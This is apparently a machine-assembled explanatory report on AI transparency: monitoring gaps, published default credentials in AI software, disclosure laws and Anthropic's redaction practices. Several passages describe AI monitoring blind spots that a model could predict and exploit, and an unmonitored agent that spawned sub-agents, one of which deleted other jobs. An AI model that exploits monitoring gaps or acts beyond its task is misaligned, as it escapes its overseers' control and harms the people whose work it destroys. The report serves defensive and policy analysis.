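Anthropic does some of this in its card for Fable 5.1. It describes its wide safety margin in words, and also tells customers that the filters let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. This helps customers choose between the two models, but it doesn't replace error rates.

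### A known gap in monitoring

The other hard case is a gap in Tarnbrook's monitoring. The system reads the claims handlers' requests but not those from an overnight program that summarises new files. Anyone who got hold of that program's virtual key could use the gateway without triggering an alert. Tarnbrook knows about the problem and needs six weeks to fix it.

Swire's point about surveillance supports keeping monitoring details secret. Attackers can learn about a filter when it blocks a request, but they can't tell from outside whether a request is monitored. They may also hold back if they aren't sure what a company can see. Bloomberg's source said the Mythos group avoided cybersecurity tasks for fear of detection, though this is one person's account.

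However, customers and regulators can't judge the system properly if they believe that the monitoring covers everything. Small inaccuracies can also mislead them. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it three days later to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Readers of the first version could have been too confident in the other components.

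In August, Anthropic faced the same choice about how it monitors AI use inside the company. It disclosed that its monitoring doesn't cover everything, that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. But according to rud.is, it withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search results and training data. Keeping them out of training data makes sense because the possible attacker is an AI model, and a company can't easily remove a fact from a model that has learned it.

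Anthropic also asked something close to the first question of the sorting test. According to the passage Zvi quotes, it had several models guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, and none named the ones it had withheld. This is some evidence that the omission keeps information from the models, but it isn't conclusive. A model working inside the company for months would have more to go on than one answering a question, and a model that wanted to exploit a weakness might not mention it.

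Anthropic shared more with an outsider, a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. As Zvi points out, the result isn't very reassuring, because the vulnerabilities Anthropic already knew about were more severe than any of the new ones.

Such gaps have already caused harm. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started more agents, also unmonitored, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. rud.is notes that Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

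Tarnbrook should therefore say in its system card that the monitoring doesn't cover all requests, and roughly what share it does cover. It should tell its regulator and an outside assessor exactly where the gap is and when it will close. Once the fix is in place, it can publish the rest.

A company that publishes only after a fix can avoid embarrassment by never finishing the fix. The assessor should therefore hold Tarnbrook to the six weeks and require it to justify any further delay. Tarnbrook could also close the gap the same day by switching off the overnight program, but claims handlers would then wait longer for summaries.

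## What makes a published default harmless?

A published default is harmless once no running system accepts it. For new installations, a product's makers can achieve this by changing what the software does at setup, and the best of these changes require almost no work from the operator. Weaker remedies rely on operators to read something and act on it. The table ranks six remedies by how little work they require from the operator.

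| Remedy | What the operator has to do | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| The installer generates a unique secret | Find the secret and keep it safe | Servers that work as a group need a way to share it |
| The software refuses to start with a known example value | Choose a secret before the first start | The first start fails, and an upgrade may fail too |
| The example contains a placeholder that can't work as a secret | Replace the placeholder | The example no longer runs as printed |
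| The software accepts only local requests until it has a secret | Nothing for a trial on one machine, then set a secret | Colleagues can't connect during the trial |
| The software forces a password change at first login | Log in and choose a password | Automated installations need an extra step |
| The manual or the log contains a warning | Notice the warning and act on it | None at setup |

### How each remedy works

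Suppose the makers of Sluice, the invented gateway, switch to generated secrets. The installer creates a long random master key, saves it in a file that only the administrator can open, and displays the file's location. Tarnbrook's engineer does no more work than before, and no other customer has the same key. Sitecore made this change after an attacker used its sample key.

Generating a secret key at installation is harder when several servers have to share it. MLflow, an open-source program that records machine-learning experiments and stores models, needs a secret key to protect its web forms against forged requests. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* tells operators to use the same key on every server. Creating a new key on each machine would break the group, so the installer has to put the key where the other servers can fetch it. If the key also encrypts stored data,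 the installer has to preserve it when the operator reinstalls the software, or the data becomes unreadable.

Software can refuse a known value by comparing the operator's secret with a built-in list each time it starts. LiteLLM's gateway now does this with its own example key. The operator can't overlook the refusal, because nothing runs until the value changes. Changing it takes a minute during a trial, but the refusal can cause an outage during an upgrade of a live system. The check catches only the values that the developers know about.

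A placeholder works only if the software rejects it, as Google's software does. For a secret that the operator chooses, the developers can leave the line blank and treat a blank as an error, or set a format requirement that the placeholder fails, such as a minimum length.

If a server accepts requests only from its own machine, an operator can try it out with a weak password or none, and strangers still can't reach it. But the software must then require a secret before it opens to the network. Ollama doesn't, which helps explain why so many Ollama servers are open to anyone. IBM's ContextForge MCP Gateway, which connects AI models to outside tools, had a similar gap. It came with a default administrator credential, but the two features that would accept it were switched off, according to GCVE's *CWE-1392 Use of Default Credentials*, a list in a public vulnerability database. IBM told operators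 to set strong passwords before switching either feature on, but relied on them to do it.

A local restriction can also fail without anyone noticing. Many servers sit behind a proxy, a program that forwards requests from outside. If the proxy runs on the same machine, those requests can look local. MLflow's developers apparently found such a gap in its built-in assistant. In version 3.18.0, from November 2026, they made the assistant's local-only check reject forwarded requests, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026).

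If the software forces a password change at first login, the shared password works only until someone uses it. This suits an administration page but not a signing key, which nobody uses to log in. It also leaves the system open between installation and the first login, when a stranger could log in and choose the new password. Some software keeps the old password in a second place. GCVE's *CWE-1188 Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* includes a 2019 flaw in IBM server firmware that let the default password keep working through one management route after the operator had changed it.

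A warning is the easiest remedy for the maker, since it breaks nothing and takes an afternoon to write. Outsiders can occasionally measure whether operators act on it.

### What happened to Apache Superset's default keys

Nobody seems to have compared all six remedies in one experiment. The closest comparison comes from the history of Apache Superset, an open-source program for exploring databases and drawing charts. Its developers tried a warning and later a refusal to start, while the security firm Horizon3.ai counted the servers that still used a published key.

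Superset uses a secret key to sign the cookie that identifies a logged-in user, so anyone who knows the key can pose as an administrator. It also gives a signed cookie to anyone who opens the login page, so the researchers could check which key a server used without logging in.

| Count | What the developers had done by then | Servers on a published key | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Told operators in the manual to replace the default key | 918 of 1,288 | 71% |
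| February 2023 | Changed the default key and added a warning to the log | 2,124 of 3,176 | 67% |
| September 2023 | Made the software refuse to start with a default key | 2,076 of 3,842 | 54% |

The changes behind the second count date from January 2022, three months after Horizon3.ai reported the problem. The new default was an instruction to replace it with something complex and random, but Superset accepted that text as a key. Thirteen months later, two-thirds of the servers still had a published key. The share was 71% on version 2.0.0 and 55% on 2.0.1, both released after the warning.

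The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers looked for one key in 2021 and four in February 2023, including one from the documentation and one from an installation template. The real improvement between those two counts could therefore be larger than four percentage points. Even so, the figures for the newer versions show that a great many operators missed or ignored the warning.

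Superset 2.1.0, released in April 2023, would not start with a default key. Redash, a similar tool, had already made the same change. *Apache Superset Part II* (Sunkavally, 2023) reported the third count, which covered a broader range of servers. The share of servers using a published key fell by 13 percentage points, but their number hardly changed, from 2,124 to 2,076. The share fell mostly because the number of other servers grew from 1,052 to 1,766. Some of these additional servers were new installations protected by the change, and others had probably been missed by the earlier search.

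The number would have fallen further if Superset had not introduced another fixed key. The refusal didn't apply to installations made with Docker Compose, which uses a ready-made file to start several programs together. In version 2.1, that file contained a new published key, which about 345 servers were using by September. Without them, about 1,730 servers would have been on a published key, nearly 400 fewer than in February, so the new key cancelled almost all of the reduction. Sunkavally points out that some operators of those 345 servers may have believed they had installed the safe version. A template for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, still had a fixed key too.

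Another 72 servers, about 2%, had keys that their operators chose but anyone could guess. A check against a list of published values doesn't catch these. Sunkavally recommended that Superset generate the key automatically instead of letting users choose it. Generation would have prevented both failures, which is the best argument for ranking it above refusal. Horizon3.ai's counts can't confirm this, though, because Superset hadn't tried generation at the time.

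The third count can't isolate the effect of the refusal either. Horizon3.ai had written to some of the affected organisations, and a few fixed their servers soon afterwards. In July 2023, DIVD (2023), a Dutch volunteer group that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, scanned for affected servers and sent out emails the next day. Publicity about the flaw must also have helped.

In SANS's *Apache Superset Misconfiguration Allows Remote Code Execution*, the security expert Lee Neely notes that an operator who replaces Superset's key also has to re-encrypt the stored database passwords. Superset includes a tool for this. In the same commentary, Curtis Dukes describes default settings as a balance between security and ease of use, and thinks vendors too often favour ease of use.

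Servers that nobody had fixed were still worth attacking. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 January 2024, according to GCVE. By then, a version that no longer accepted the old default had been available for nine months.

### How long MLflow's default password lasted

MLflow doesn't require a login unless the operator turns on authentication. Turning it on creates an administrator account, which had a default password until September 2026. The developers published the password in the manual and recommended changing it as soon as possible.

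A researcher at Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend's programme for finding flaws, reported the password to MLflow in October 2025. In February, Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) announced that MLflow had corrected the problem, and gave the number of the code change. But MLflow's release notes for version 3.8.0 list that change as a fix for a different flaw, which involved file paths.

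The mistake matters because other security tools depend on such records. Tenable's *MLflow < 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)*, an entry for a widely used scanner, gives 3.8.0 as the first safe version. The scanner reads only the version number the server reports and doesn't try the password. For months, an operator could have upgraded to 3.8.0, run the scanner and got a clean result while the default password still worked.

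In April 2026, Gopinath (2026) found the password still in MLflow's source code, and the article's title includes it. The maintainers replied that it was not a remote vulnerability. They considered the operator at fault, since an operator had to turn on authentication and then skip the documented step of setting a different password. They did agree that MLflow should warn operators, and they added a warning at startup.

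Gopinath objected that the maintainers had confused the mistake an operator must make with the access an attacker needs. Once a server is running with the default password, an attacker needs no prior access. That seems to describe the attack correctly. The maintainers are also right about the cause, but this is a weak defense because the operators at risk had turned on authentication to make their servers safer. Other makers have taken the same position as the maintainers. Mage AI, which makes a tool for building data pipelines, refused to treat an insecure default as a vulnerability after a researcher had followed up for seven months.

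MLflow's warning first appeared in version 3.12.0, according to Gopinath, or in 3.13.0, according to the release notes in *github mlflow/mlflow v3.13.0*. It appears if the configuration file contains the default password. But MLflow uses that password only when it first creates the administrator account, so an operator who saw the warning later and edited the file would presumably silence it without changing the account's password.

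On 17 September 2026, in version 3.16.1, the developers removed the default password and listed this as a breaking change, meaning existing setups might stop working. This was four months after they added the warning and eleven months after the first report. Removal protects new installations without relying on anyone to read a log. It probably doesn't change the password on older servers, because MLflow keeps its accounts in a database that survives an upgrade, so the operators of those servers still have to change it themselves.

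MLflow 3.17.0, released on 7 October, refuses to start with authentication switched on if the operator hasn't set the secret key for web forms. The entry in Releasebot's copy of the release notes mentions only a missing key. The manual's example for setting this key used a sample value, which a check for a missing key would accept. LiteLLM's check is stricter because it also rejects the published value.

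### Software that relied on its manual

When a system relies on its manual to get a default key replaced, it may give operators little indication of whether that has been done. FUXA, a program for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, used a built-in key to sign the tokens that prove who a user is. Operators who turned on authentication were supposed to follow the documentation and replace the key by hand, because the settings screen had no option for it. According to GCVE, the server could appear to be in secure mode while it still accepted tokens signed with the publicly known key, so operators would have seen the same status whether or not they had replaced it. FUXA's developers corrected the flaw in version 1.2.10, in early 2026.

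The developers of Eclipse aeriOS, which manages computing across many devices and data centres, changed the software and added a written warning in the same repair. Its identity manager, which controls logins for the other components, had fixed passwords for its administrator and its database, and both the manager and the database were open to the network by default. It also had test users with known passwords. In September 2026 the developers made the installer generate a random administrator password and restricted the database to internal connections. They kept the test users, but added a warning to the documentation that operators must remove them or change their passwords before real use.

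Every new aeriOS installation gets the random password, even if nobody has read the manual. The test users stay until somebody removes them, and if operators behave like Superset's, many of these accounts will still be there years later. Test users are useful to developers, but the installer could create them only on request. The project fixed the passwords before publishing an official release, so few live systems should have the old ones, and GCVE records no exploitation.

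Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI workloads over many machines, had no password to publish because it accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it. Its maker, Anyscale, told users in the documentation to run it only inside a trusted network. When researchers reported the missing authentication as a flaw in 2023, Anyscale disputed it, arguing that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the surrounding network has to protect it. This argument has some merit, because a program that runs arbitrary code is risky to put on the internet even with a password.

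But many operators did put Ray on the internet. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for seven months, using them to mine cryptocurrency and collecting the credentials stored on them. Anyscale then released a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. Oligo described a second campaign against the same weakness in November 2025, and around that time Ray added optional token authentication. Anyone who followed Anyscale's advice was safe from these attacks, but the advice didn't reach or didn't persuade the operators who needed it.

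### What laws and standards require

Since 29 April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have banned shared default passwords on consumer devices in the UK. Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user, and makers can't generate the unique ones from a simple counter or public information. The law covers products such as cameras and smart speakers and the software that comes with them, so it applies to an AI assistant inside a speaker but not to an AI gateway that a company downloads and installs on its own server.

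The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader because it also covers software sold by itself. From 11 December 2027, makers must supply products with a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. These requirements don't single out default passwords, but a gateway that accepts the administrator key published in its manual seems unlikely to meet them. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

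Much AI software is open source, and the Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Organisations that support such projects without selling them have lighter duties. Whether the Act applies to the makers of an AI tool can therefore depend on how they earn money from it. The Act would probably cover a gateway with a paid edition for companies, or at least that edition, but it would not cover a hobbyist's gateway with the same flaw.

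The remaining rules are voluntary unless a contract or another law makes them binding. EN 303 645, a consumer device standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has essentially the same password rule as the UK. ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, is more relevant here but less specific about defaults. Under that standard, developers and operators should control access to models, data and APIs.

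In December 2023, CISA asked software makers to stop shipping default passwords. It suggested giving each installation its own setup password, or one that expires once setup is complete. Both suggestions belong near the top of the ranking because neither depends on a warning. The guidance also applies to AI software, but CISA can't fine a company for ignoring it.

IEC 62443-4-1, a standard for developing industrial control products, appears to conflict with this because it requires makers to describe default accounts in the manual and explain how to change their names and passwords. Operators need this information to find forgotten accounts like SAP's sample client.

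The duty to list accounts doesn't require a shared password. Sluice's makers could state in the manual that the installer creates one administrator account, describe what the account can do, and explain where the installer saves its random password and how to replace it. This would meet the requirement without publishing anything that gives access to a customer's system. If a product still has a shared password, the makers face a conflict, because operators need to know about it but attackers could use the same information. The makers can resolve this conflict by changing the product. Leaving the account out of the manual would mainly hide it from operators.

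### A procedure for publishers

A publisher that may have printed a working credential can find it and deal with it in five steps.

1. Scan the documents for secrets. The search should include example files, installation templates and tutorials as well as the manual. Secret scanners look mainly for the formats of real keys and for random-looking strings, so they can miss an example credential made of ordinary words. A publisher can find more by listing every setting that holds a secret and searching for the names of those settings. Known values can go into automatic checks. By September 2023, CodeQL, a tool that examines source code for flaws, had gained a check for default keys of the kind Superset used.

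2. Test every example as a stranger would. A tester installs the product on a clean machine by following the manual word for word, once for each installation method. From a second machine, the tester then tries every credential in the documents, and also tries to get in with none. After changing the password as instructed, the tester tries the old one again by every route, which would have exposed the flaw in IBM's firmware. A test like this also finds ordinary mistakes. In MLflow's manual, the sample code logged in as the built-in administrator with a different password from the default printed just above it. The code would have failed on a fresh installation, and an operator could have made it work by adopting the sample's weak password.

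3. Correct the old versions. Earlier editions of a manual often stay online, where people and AI agents can still find them. In one older edition, MLflow had printed the default password inside a sample configuration file, ready for copying. The publisher should replace such values with placeholders that the software rejects, and add a dated note that the page used to contain a working credential. It can also publish a list of hashes, as Microsoft did. Other projects that package the software may have copied the example and should hear about the change too.

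4. Block the leaked value in the next release. The block has to cover every published value and every installation method, or it will leave a gap like the one in Superset's Docker Compose file. It should also cover existing accounts, where editing a configuration file may change nothing. A program that stores only scrambled passwords can still run the published one through the same calculation and see whether the results match. Publishers should then make sure that vulnerability databases give the right version. IBM's record for ContextForge gives 1.0.7 as the last affected version in one place and 1.0.9 in another, so an operator running 1.0.8 can't tell from the record whether it is safe.

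5. Notify existing users, because a block protects only those who upgrade. Makers of commercial software can write to their customers. Open-source projects often don't know who uses their software, but a group such as DIVD may be able to find exposed servers and contact the owners. The message should explain how to check for the published value and how to replace it without losing encrypted data. It should also describe the signs of a break-in. A second scan a few months later, like those Horizon3.ai ran, will show how many owners acted on the message.

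## What must be published, and what does the law allow to be withheld?

Laws on default passwords regulate how products behave, but several newer rules cover what AI companies must write about their systems and who may read it. None of these newer rules requires a company to publish a credential or anything else that would give a stranger access. They all let companies withhold some sensitive details, and they differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company can see what it withheld.

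### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a frontier developer releases a new model of this size, or a substantially changed one, it must publish a transparency report containing:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
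- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A system card that covers these points counts as the report. Large developers must also publish the safety framework, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

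A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose Fenwick, the invented developer, removes a paragraph about how it monitors misuse. The note "Redacted for public safety" gives a reason but doesn't tell readers what is missing. Fenwick could instead write, "We removed a paragraph on the signals that trigger an alert, because users could learn to avoid them." That note describes the missing text without helping anyone avoid the alerts. The shorter note probably doesn't meet the legal duty, although Fenwick could argue that public safety prevented it from writing more.

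Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Lawmakers removed that provision, along with independent audits from 2030, to answer opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025).

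Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. But unauthorized access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and the definition doesn't mention unauthorized use of a model through its ordinary service. The contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission did not access its weights, so a similar incident would probably not require a report unless it caused serious harm.

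### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same transparency report contents, five reasons for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period as SB 53.

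According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original bill would have let the state's attorney general ask for a developer's unredacted safety protocol. It would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended law contains neither provision.

It goes further than California's law in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also be able to make rules. According to the New York State Senate, the office may consider further publication requirements and may have developers send it their safety frameworks. It might be able to use this power to ask for unredacted frameworks, although the clause doesn't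 mention redactions.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act bases its documentation duties on what a system is for. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or set life insurance prices for individuals. Tarnbrook's assistant only summarises claims files, so it probably isn't high-risk.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must supply instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use the system. *Article 13* of the Act requires these instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, cybersecurity and known risks. They must also explain how people should supervise the system, what hardware and maintenance it needs, and how to collect its logs.

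These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

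Providers must also prepare more detailed technical documentation for authorities and the bodies that certify products. If a company changes someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and provide "targeted technical access" for testing where relevant. It may therefore have to give that company a way to access the system, but it doesn't have to publish one. The original provider can avoid this duty to share by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

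### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are built into other companies' products. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on its model, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to models with public weights and a free, open-source licence, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

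The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, includes a form for this documentation. Tick boxes show whether each item is for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or companies that build on the model. All three can get basic facts such as the model's name and release date. The AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while companies that build on the model get only a range. Those companies also get what they need to connect the model to their own software, but only the authorities can get the figures for training computation and energy use.

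The groups also get their information in different ways. Companies that build on the model should receive theirs without asking, and can normally expect an answer to further questions within 14 days. The developer keeps the authorities' part until the AI Office requests it, for itself or for a national authority, and the AI Office must explain why it needs the information. Tarnbrook could therefore expect Fenwick to tell it how to integrate Alder 2, but a national regulator asking how Fenwick trained the model would have to go through the AI Office.

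The Code also covers safety reports for models with systemic risk. Developers that sign this part agree to give the AI Office their reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, developers publish a summary, which may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This is stronger than California's arrangement because an authority gets the fuller version without first having to suspect a problem. But the European Union notes that following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

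### What the authorities must keep secret

Under *Article 78*, the European Commission, national authorities, certification bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act must keep the documents they receive confidential to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and security interests. They may request only the data they need for their work, and they must store it securely and delete it afterwards, as a separate guide to the article explains. These precautions are sensible because an office holding unredacted safety reports from several developers would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

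Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because regulators must meet a test of strict necessity while a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. In practice, the claim alone is often enough to block access. Margoni and King (2026) read the article more favourably. They point out that its protection of trade secrets is subject to exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, including lawful disclosure in the public interest, so neither secrecy nor transparency always takes priority.

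The Oxford criticism applies more to what the public learns than to what a determined regulator can see. Article 78 tells authorities how to treat information they have obtained, and it doesn't give companies a general right to refuse a request. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can search business premises, fine companies for incomplete answers and order access to the systems it supervises, including products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission has similar powers over the models themselves. But a company that labels everything a trade secret can still slow an investigation, and the regulator then has to be careful about what it publishes.

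### The US federal control on manuals

American federal agencies choose their security measures from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its controls, SA-5, requires an agency to obtain or write administrator documentation that explains how to install, configure and operate its systems securely and how to use their security functions. The documentation must also describe known vulnerabilities in the way administrators configure and use the system. If no such documentation exists, the agency must record its attempts to get it and take whatever action its own policy requires.

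SA-5 doesn't require agencies to publish documentation. Each agency decides which staff receive it, and NIST advises that material about vulnerabilities may need extra protection. If an agency installed Sluice, its administrators would need to know about the sample master key, but the agency would not have to tell anyone else. The control applies to the agency's documentation, so it has little effect on the manual that Sluice's makers have already put on the web, which is the copy attackers are likely to read.

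### How the rules compare

The table leaves out the public summary of training data that the EU requires, because it has little to do with access or configuration.

| Rules | What the public sees | What others see | Who decides on a redaction | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report and safety framework | Office of Emergency Services: summaries about internal use | The developer | No authority has an express right to the full copy |
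| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Department of Financial Services: the same summaries | The developer | As in California, unless the new office adds a rule |
| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Instructions for use, for many of the listed uses | Deployers: the instructions. Authorities: technical documentation | The Act gives no general right to redact the instructions | National authorities or the AI Office |
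| EU, general-purpose models | Sometimes a summary of the safety report | Companies building on the model: integration details. Authorities: fuller documentation | The developer, for the public summary | The AI Office |
| NIST SA-5 | Nothing | Staff chosen by the agency: administrator manuals | The agency | The agency's assessors and auditors |

### Do any of the rules require a usable access detail?

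The two state laws require only a website and a way to contact the developer, neither of which gives access to the developer's systems. New York also requires large developers to give the state the names and details of three contacts. The state will publish a list of these developers but leave out those details, which could help someone impersonate a regulator or choose an employee to deceive.

The EU's form for general-purpose models comes closer, because a developer can give the web address of its service as evidence that a model is authentic. That address is usually public already. The Commission can also require API access to evaluate a general-purpose model. The developer would then have to issue a working credential, but only to the Commission or its experts.

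Instructions for high-risk systems need more care because many of them will become public. Providers must register most systems with the listed uses in an EU database and include the instructions for use. The public will be able to read all entries except those in sensitive areas such as law enforcement and border control. If the instructions contain a default administrator password, registration would put it in a searchable public database, next to a description of the system it opens. Article 13 does not require password values, so the instructions can be complete without them. Providers have until December 2027 to remove them.

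The setup guides that have exposed working credentials mostly fall outside the disclosure laws. Sluice's makers have never trained a frontier model, and a gateway isn't normally a high-risk system in itself. The same is true of LiteLLM. These laws neither required the company to print its example key nor prohibited it from doing so.

### Can anyone catch an excessive redaction?

One objection to the state laws is that their reasons for redaction could cover almost anything. Nearly every detail of how a company tests or monitors its models has some commercial value, so a developer could call it a trade secret. The developer alone also decides whether a redaction is necessary, and it may be tempted to remove merely embarrassing passages.

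A developer that removes an embarrassing passage must still keep the full copy for five years, and an attorney general who sued could presumably demand it. That probably deters the worst abuses. But the developer holds the copy, and nobody has to look at it. An attorney general would first need a reason to suspect something, and the main clue would be the developer's own description of what it removed.

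Employees could provide better clues. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, although lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. Both states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If Fenwick removed the only paragraph describing a serious weakness but kept a claim that its safeguards were strong, the remaining text might break that rule. The penalty would do little to deter a large company. Lawmakers reduced California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it.

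The states could improve this by giving an authority the right to see the full copy, as New York's original bill did. Officials could read it at the developer's office without taking it away, which would address the usual worry that another copy could leak.

Even that right would not cover details that a developer never wrote in the report. The redaction rules apply to text removed from a document, while both states require only summaries of the risk assessments. If Fenwick never mentions its monitoring gap in the summary, it has redacted nothing, so it has nothing to explain and no fuller version of the report to keep. A developer that wants to avoid questions therefore has an incentive to write a thin summary instead of a detailed one with visible redactions. New York's new office could reduce that incentive by using its rule-making power to specify what a summary must contain.

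## Do redactions hide safety information in practice?

Redactions sometimes hide safety information, but those that an outsider has checked hid very little. The reports omitted more information than the redactions removed. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published rules for its redactions and let the outside evaluator METR read the removed passages of two reports. In August 2026, it also published its model's criticism of a redaction.

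### Anthropic's rules

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it aims to keep redactions in its Risk Reports to a minimum. It gives four reasons for redacting: legal duties, including contracts with other companies; intellectual property; public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm; and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, so Anthropic can also redact for other reasons.

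Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction but only aims to give a reason, and it warns that many reasons will be very general. Even the February report's missing appendix, explained only by a footnote about public safety, would meet this standard.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each report unredacted, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. Employees can therefore object if they think the public version hides too much, and Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. They would presumably still have to keep the redacted text secret.

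Anthropic must get an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors) can each decide that a report meets this description.

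Requiring both conditions leaves a large gap. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that none of its models was highly capable in this sense, so it could have redacted most of that report without involving a reviewer. That judgment may change fairly soon. Zvi describes a test in which models diagnose engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company's best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

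The Trust can also ask for a review of any Risk Report. It got this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewer, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had not asked for a review when the August report came out, and Zvi thinks it should at least do so next time.

The terms for a full review are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it receives everything except what the law forbids Anthropic to share or what Anthropic must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewer says publicly whether the stated reasons for the redactions are sound, whether the redactions strike a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they bear on any disagreement with the report. It can publish anything else except confidential information. However, Anthropic may send the reviewer the report up to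 a week after the board receives it. The chief executive has already approved the report by then, so a critical review can correct the public record but may come too late to change the decision.

These rules bind only Anthropic. California requires every large frontier developer, including OpenAI and Google, to describe and justify its redactions, regardless of its own policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes Risk Reports and hopes other companies will adopt them, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

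### Five redactions that an outsider read

Anthropic was showing redacted text to outsiders before it wrote these rules. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had redacted from a pilot report on sabotage risk and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, called this kind of scheme a great way to report risks without leaking sensitive information.

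METR did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its findings in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had removed five passages, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR accepted the intellectual property labels, although one of those four passages was only commercially sensitive. It thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security, meaning the protection of the company's own systems.

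METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, so the redactions in this report hid very little safety information.

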